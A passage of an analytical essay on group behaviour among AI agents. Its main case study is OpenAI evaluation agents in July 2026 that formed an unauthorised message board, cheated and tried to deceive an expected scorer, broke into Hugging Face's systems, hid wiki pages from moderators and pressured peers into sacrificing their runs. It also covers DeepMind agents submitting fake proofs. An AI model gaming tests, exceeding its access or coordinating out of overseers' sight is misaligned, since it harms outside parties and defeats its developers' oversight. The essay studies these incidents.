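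Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may recognise the game and reproduce results from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that models asked about the game assumed they had a single partner and thought it best to keep any letter that had worked. Agents that stuck to this rule would never give in to a minority. The answer is convincing on that point, although matching one's latest partners takes very little social understanding.

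The naming game helps explain how a few agents can change a large group without a leader, and why tests of a single agent can't predict when that will happen. But its thresholds don't apply to DeepMind's group. In the game, a new letter is useless until others adopt it, so a minority that is too small fails. Cheating in DeepMind's group needed no minimum number of cheaters to survive, because a fake proof earned credit even if nobody else cheated. The letters in the game were also equally good and broke no rule, and players had no way to object. DeepMind's cheaters also didn't convert the majority before the problems ran out.

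### Did the group's aims drift?

By the end of the run, 48 per cent of the accepted proofs were fake, although 86 of the 100 agents had never cheated. The group's results had departed from its purpose while most members still held to it. This resembles a failure of the second condition of stability more than gradual drift, because the pool filled with fakes while only the five converts clearly changed their behaviour.

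It is uncertain whether such a change would last. Among agents in Vaid's experiments that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Prover-theta's saved method might last longer, since it recorded exactly how to cheat.

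Giving each agent separate credit did not visibly protect the group, and it pushed some agents to cheat by making them rivals. In the 2024 proposal for a collective of independent learning agents, independence was expected to limit the harm from any one agent, but here automatic sharing spread one agent's discovery to the rest. This isn't a fair test of that proposal, because its agents work on different tasks and don't compete.

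There is also no good evidence that the objectors had different goals. All the agents had the same model and instructions, and differed only in their personas, what each saw and when, and the randomness in how a language model writes. Chance and circumstance could be enough to explain the split. Among Vaid's Terra agents, which faced the same choice and could see one accepted cheat, 58 per cent cheated. Groups don't always split like this. In July 2026, nearly all of OpenAI's evaluation agents joined a collective.

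According to tbreak, the split between cheaters, converts and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. It may still be particular to Gemini 3.1 Pro, or to a contest with a weak grader. At least one whistleblower, prover-phi, suspected that the problems were a test of its honesty, and might have behaved differently otherwise. Running the group again with the same personas would help to show whether dissent comes from the personas or from chance. If the same specialists objected each time, their personas would be the likely cause. Giving each agent its own problems would show whether the cheating depended on rivalry.

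## OpenAI's evaluation agents that formed a collective in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart set up their own message board, whereas DeepMind had given its hundred agents a board and asked them to work together. Each OpenAI agent had its own task and score, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. For about four days they shared discoveries, divided up work and gave one another orders. They also tried to deceive the automated scorer they expected to judge them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

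The most detailed account of how the group worked is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and drew on the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, ending on 13 July, and could remove non-public details from their report.

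The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The agents' own messages are therefore better evidence than Sol's counts of how many agents had a particular motive.

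### Impossible tasks and a shared board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them at once, each in its own isolated environment. About 95 per cent of those that joined the collective ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on Sol. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken that way.

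Most members of the collective were working on tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these made up 198 of the 898 tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the collective.

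The main board began when an agent called PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in an internal software store that it had noticed other agents using. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched.

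Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without solving it. But agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the code for its task, because they expected the scorer to find the evidence.

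OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. None of them could test this safely, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. The mistaken belief that a check existed spread through the board as efficiently as discoveries did, and most of the group's later work went into solving a problem that didn't exist.

### How the agents divided the work

Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's traffic with simple text patterns:

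| Kind of message | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and assignments | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Agents usually gave information without asking for anything back. The investigators found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to run a process for another if the other did the same, but these were a tiny part of the traffic. Some agents that happened to have identical tasks formed teams.

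About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself to PHASEONE10841. The older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer called the older agent "my predecessor" and became the group's main coordinator.

This coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other agents were directing most of the attack. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

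### HOLD, VETO and signed messages

Agents that shared tools and files could easily ruin one another's work, as the Claude agents building a game had done. The group developed labels to prevent this. Agents used HOLD to ask others to pause, VETO to block a proposal, and "owner" to mark the one agent allowed to change something.

In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but wasn't supposed to replace the file on its own. It tested the copy, looked up how the group had handled an earlier emergency, and announced a countdown so that others could veto the restoration. No one did, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. In a less careful case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

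Nobody could enforce these rules. One agent issued a HOLD, found that another agent had overwritten its work anyway, and wrote, in the investigators' paraphrase, that somebody "reckless or malign" had done it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had "ignored our pause requests" and were blocking its queue.

Some conventions caught on only after more than one attempt. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. This time others copied it, and one of the later mailboxes collected 124 entries.

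Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. An agent published a public key with its name, and others could use the key to check that later messages came from whoever had published it. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

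A signature shows that two messages have the same sender, but not that the sender is honest or has authority. It still lets a group track who has done what, which retaliation and reputation both require. These agents used signatures mainly to confirm orders.

### From one task to an outside company

The group's work changed direction twice in under three days. On the first evening, agents mostly asked for help with their own tasks. By 10 July, most messages were about projects to make any agent's cheating look legitimate to the scorer. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

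No agent planned this sequence. PHASEONE10841 had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might help, and asked on the board how to get access. Other agents joined the search, and when one found a weakness, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, although some may have taken part only briefly.

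Sol labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or tools that the group could share | 66 |
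| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program in their task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

If these labels are roughly right, most agents never gave up their original aim of passing the test. They changed what they were willing to do to pass, and each step seemed to serve the one before. This is a different kind of drift from the one in Anthropic's language contest, where two agents abandoned their users' requests.

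OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent noticed the change as it happened: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that Sol had classed as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The group didn't break up through quarrels or desertion. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages, so the conventions outlasted the agents that had invented them. Four days is too short to tell whether the group would have held together on its own.

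### Why agents joined an attack they judged wrong

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Others treated the group's approval as permission. An agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. A second agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no more right to approve the action than the first did.

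A few agents refused. After reading about the attack, one wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" and left the board alone. Another proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for "CONSENT or VETO". A second agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The agent that cast the veto was helping to break into the company at the time. Anderson concludes from this and similar incidents that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

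Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found no case in which an agent tried to tell a human what was happening, though in between three and six cases an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one, and some raised their concerns on the board instead. The objectors in DeepMind's group, by contrast, had a feedback channel and were losing problems to the cheaters. OpenAI's agents lost nothing when others cheated and had much to learn from the cheaters.

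### Agents that risked their own scores

The group could answer some of its questions only through experiments that might ruin the task of the agent running them. In one kind of experiment, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted its answer. Its run would be over by then, so it could not use the result, and a mistake might make its submission fail. In another kind, an agent disabled the program its task depended on and had no way to restore it, an outcome other agents called "permadeath".

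The agents gave up a chance of passing and, in some cases, a large amount of unused working time. Commentators wrote that they had "sacrificed themselves", a phrase that Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, finds too dramatic. Every run ends when the agent submits its work or uses up its budget.

At first, agents volunteered for the experiments on the scorer. An agent called 49903 proposed them, and several others that were nearly out of budget tried them within hours. When the coordinator became interested, it appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard.

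KAM1196A had promised to disable its program but tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that it was already poisoned, so it had no score to lose, and that the result "saves hundreds", then asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its instinct was to keep its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. It decided to comply, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. Another agent, with a very large budget left, asked itself whether stopping would forfeit its chance. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

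Agent 49903 had suggested the experiments but removed its own minutes before the end. Shortly before submitting, it had estimated that the version it had prepared would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil its submission in more than 20 per cent. It also thought the group already had good evidence on the main question.

A simple calculation shows how little concern for others such a choice requires. Let p be an agent's chance of still passing its own task, which it loses by running the experiment. Suppose the result raises the chance of passing by g for each of n other agents. If the agent gives another agent's score a weight w relative to its own, the experiment is worthwhile when

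w × n × g > p.

A purely selfish agent has a w of 0 and never volunteers, however hopeless its own task. Suppose the result would raise the chances of 300 agents by 1 percentage point each. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing should then volunteer if its w is above about 0.007, and one with a 50 per cent chance should volunteer if its w is above about 0.17. A very slight concern for others is therefore enough when the group is large and the agent expects to fail anyway. This also explains why recruiters told agents that hundreds would benefit and that their own scores were already lost.

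### Common interest

The agents' behaviour has at least three possible explanations. One is that they cooperated because they all had the same goal. If so, most members would have come from the impossible tasks, and they would have shared most freely when they lost nothing by sharing. Both were true. Every stuck agent was trying to find a general way to pass, and a method that worked for one would work for the rest.

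Agents with a common interest can still free-ride. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't notice any free-riding, although agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks. None of the twelve systematic searches they list was for free-riding, so they could have missed some. But an agent with an impossible task had almost nothing to gain from free-riding, because it had little else to do with its budget and got nothing for saving it. The group therefore met the second condition of stability without needing a rule to enforce it.

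This explanation doesn't account for the experiments whose benefits came only after an agent's run had ended. A selfish agent would have had no reason to run them, even if its own score was already lost. One agent that ran such an experiment wrote that it wouldn't see the result but that helping was "altruistic".

### Habits from training

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. If this training explains why the collective formed, the agents should look for partners even without the tool, and help those partners even when they gain nothing themselves. They should also already have been behaving this way before July 2026.

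OpenAI found rare cases during training in which agents without the tool had left notes for one another in shared systems. The earliest note on the software store dates from 12 May, when an agent asked whether others had a missing file. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from multi-agent training, and says further training then reinforced it. The more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, became more common as training went on. In early July, engineers cleared an earlier board without understanding what it was for. When the tests restarted, agents built new boards within about a day.

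OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted 18,000 messages there under 3,700 names they had chosen. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison begins on 24 May and shows about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. When agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

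*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters revealed it. The wiki is useful evidence because the agents had answers to trade, so at least some of their tasks were possible. Posting an answer or saving a page for others also doesn't directly raise an agent's own score, though the agent may hope for answers in return.

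Comparisons with other developers' models are less clear. *AI Village* is a long-running experiment in which models from several companies work together. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that many of the experiment's agents drifted from their assigned goals, but that researchers hadn't seen any drift in order to pursue goals for the collective. Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another when their tasks clashed, but the tasks of OpenAI's agents didn't clash. However, Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also made unauthorised message boards, so OpenAI's training can't be the only cause of these boards.

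Multi-agent training would explain self-sacrifice best if it had rewarded each agent for the whole group's result, as in reward mixing. Giving up a score could then have earned an agent more in training than protecting it. OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the reward, and it removed some details of the main model's training from the investigators' report. Agents trained on the group's total score would act as if w were 1, so in the example above, even an agent sure to pass should volunteer. The agents' hesitations suggest that they cared much less about others than this, or doubted that the results would be useful. Agent 49903's withdrawal doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agent expected its result to add little. If that result raised a hundred agents' chances by 0.1 percentage points each, the total gain of 0.1 would be less than the agent's own risk of 0.2, even with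 w at 1.

Models might also have learned from human writing to protect their peers. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that agents used various tactics to keep other agents from being deleted, without being told to. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who expected this because models learn from people, who tend to protect one another. Critics replied that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, said they used the term "peer-preservation" to describe an outcome, without claiming a motive. The study makes it more plausible that agents would help one another without a group reward, but it doesn't show why OpenAI's agents did.

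### Obedience to other agents' messages

Agents that work with tools routinely act on text they read, and subagents receive their tasks from other agents, so OpenAI's agents may have treated the board's messages as instructions. If so, whether an agent makes a sacrifice should depend more on orders and pressure than on any estimate of the benefit, and agents should rarely make sacrifices when nobody asks.

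Obedience may be one of the habits that training produced, and several cases fit this explanation. One recruit wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." The agent with a six-minute deadline dropped its objection when GO arrived, although it had learned nothing new about whether the action was right. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions, and one researcher told them that training in collaboration could explain this.

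But agent 49903 had no orders when it proposed the first experiments, and the early volunteers joined before the coordinator appointed recruiters. Other agents argued, delayed, issued vetoes or ignored a HOLD. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table cited an assignment as a reason for joining the attack. Obedience explains how recruiters could overcome an agent's doubts better than it explains why some agents volunteered.

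Common interest is the best explanation for the free exchange of information, and training probably explains why agents looked for one another and why some helped at their own expense. Pressure from other agents then led some of them to make sacrifices they would otherwise have avoided. An experiment could separate these causes. Giving agents solvable tasks would reduce their common interest in a general cheat. Removing orders and recruiters from the board would show how many agents volunteer unprompted, and testing a version of the model without multi-agent training would show how much of the behaviour depends on that training. A smaller test could use the existing transcripts to compare agents whose tasks some model had solved with agents whose tasks no model had solved.

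### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting on tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. This would remove much of the common interest that led the agents to form the collective, since few would need a general cheat if they could earn credit by reporting that their task was impossible.

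The company is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even when peers are persuasive. This should help against recruiters and unauthorised orders to GO, but it should help less against agents that volunteer. It could also make agents worse at legitimate teamwork if they learn to ignore useful information as well as orders from strangers.

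The July agents ran without ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. In later tests, OpenAI found that using them could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions the July agents received, so outsiders can't judge how strongly the wording encouraged them to keep going.
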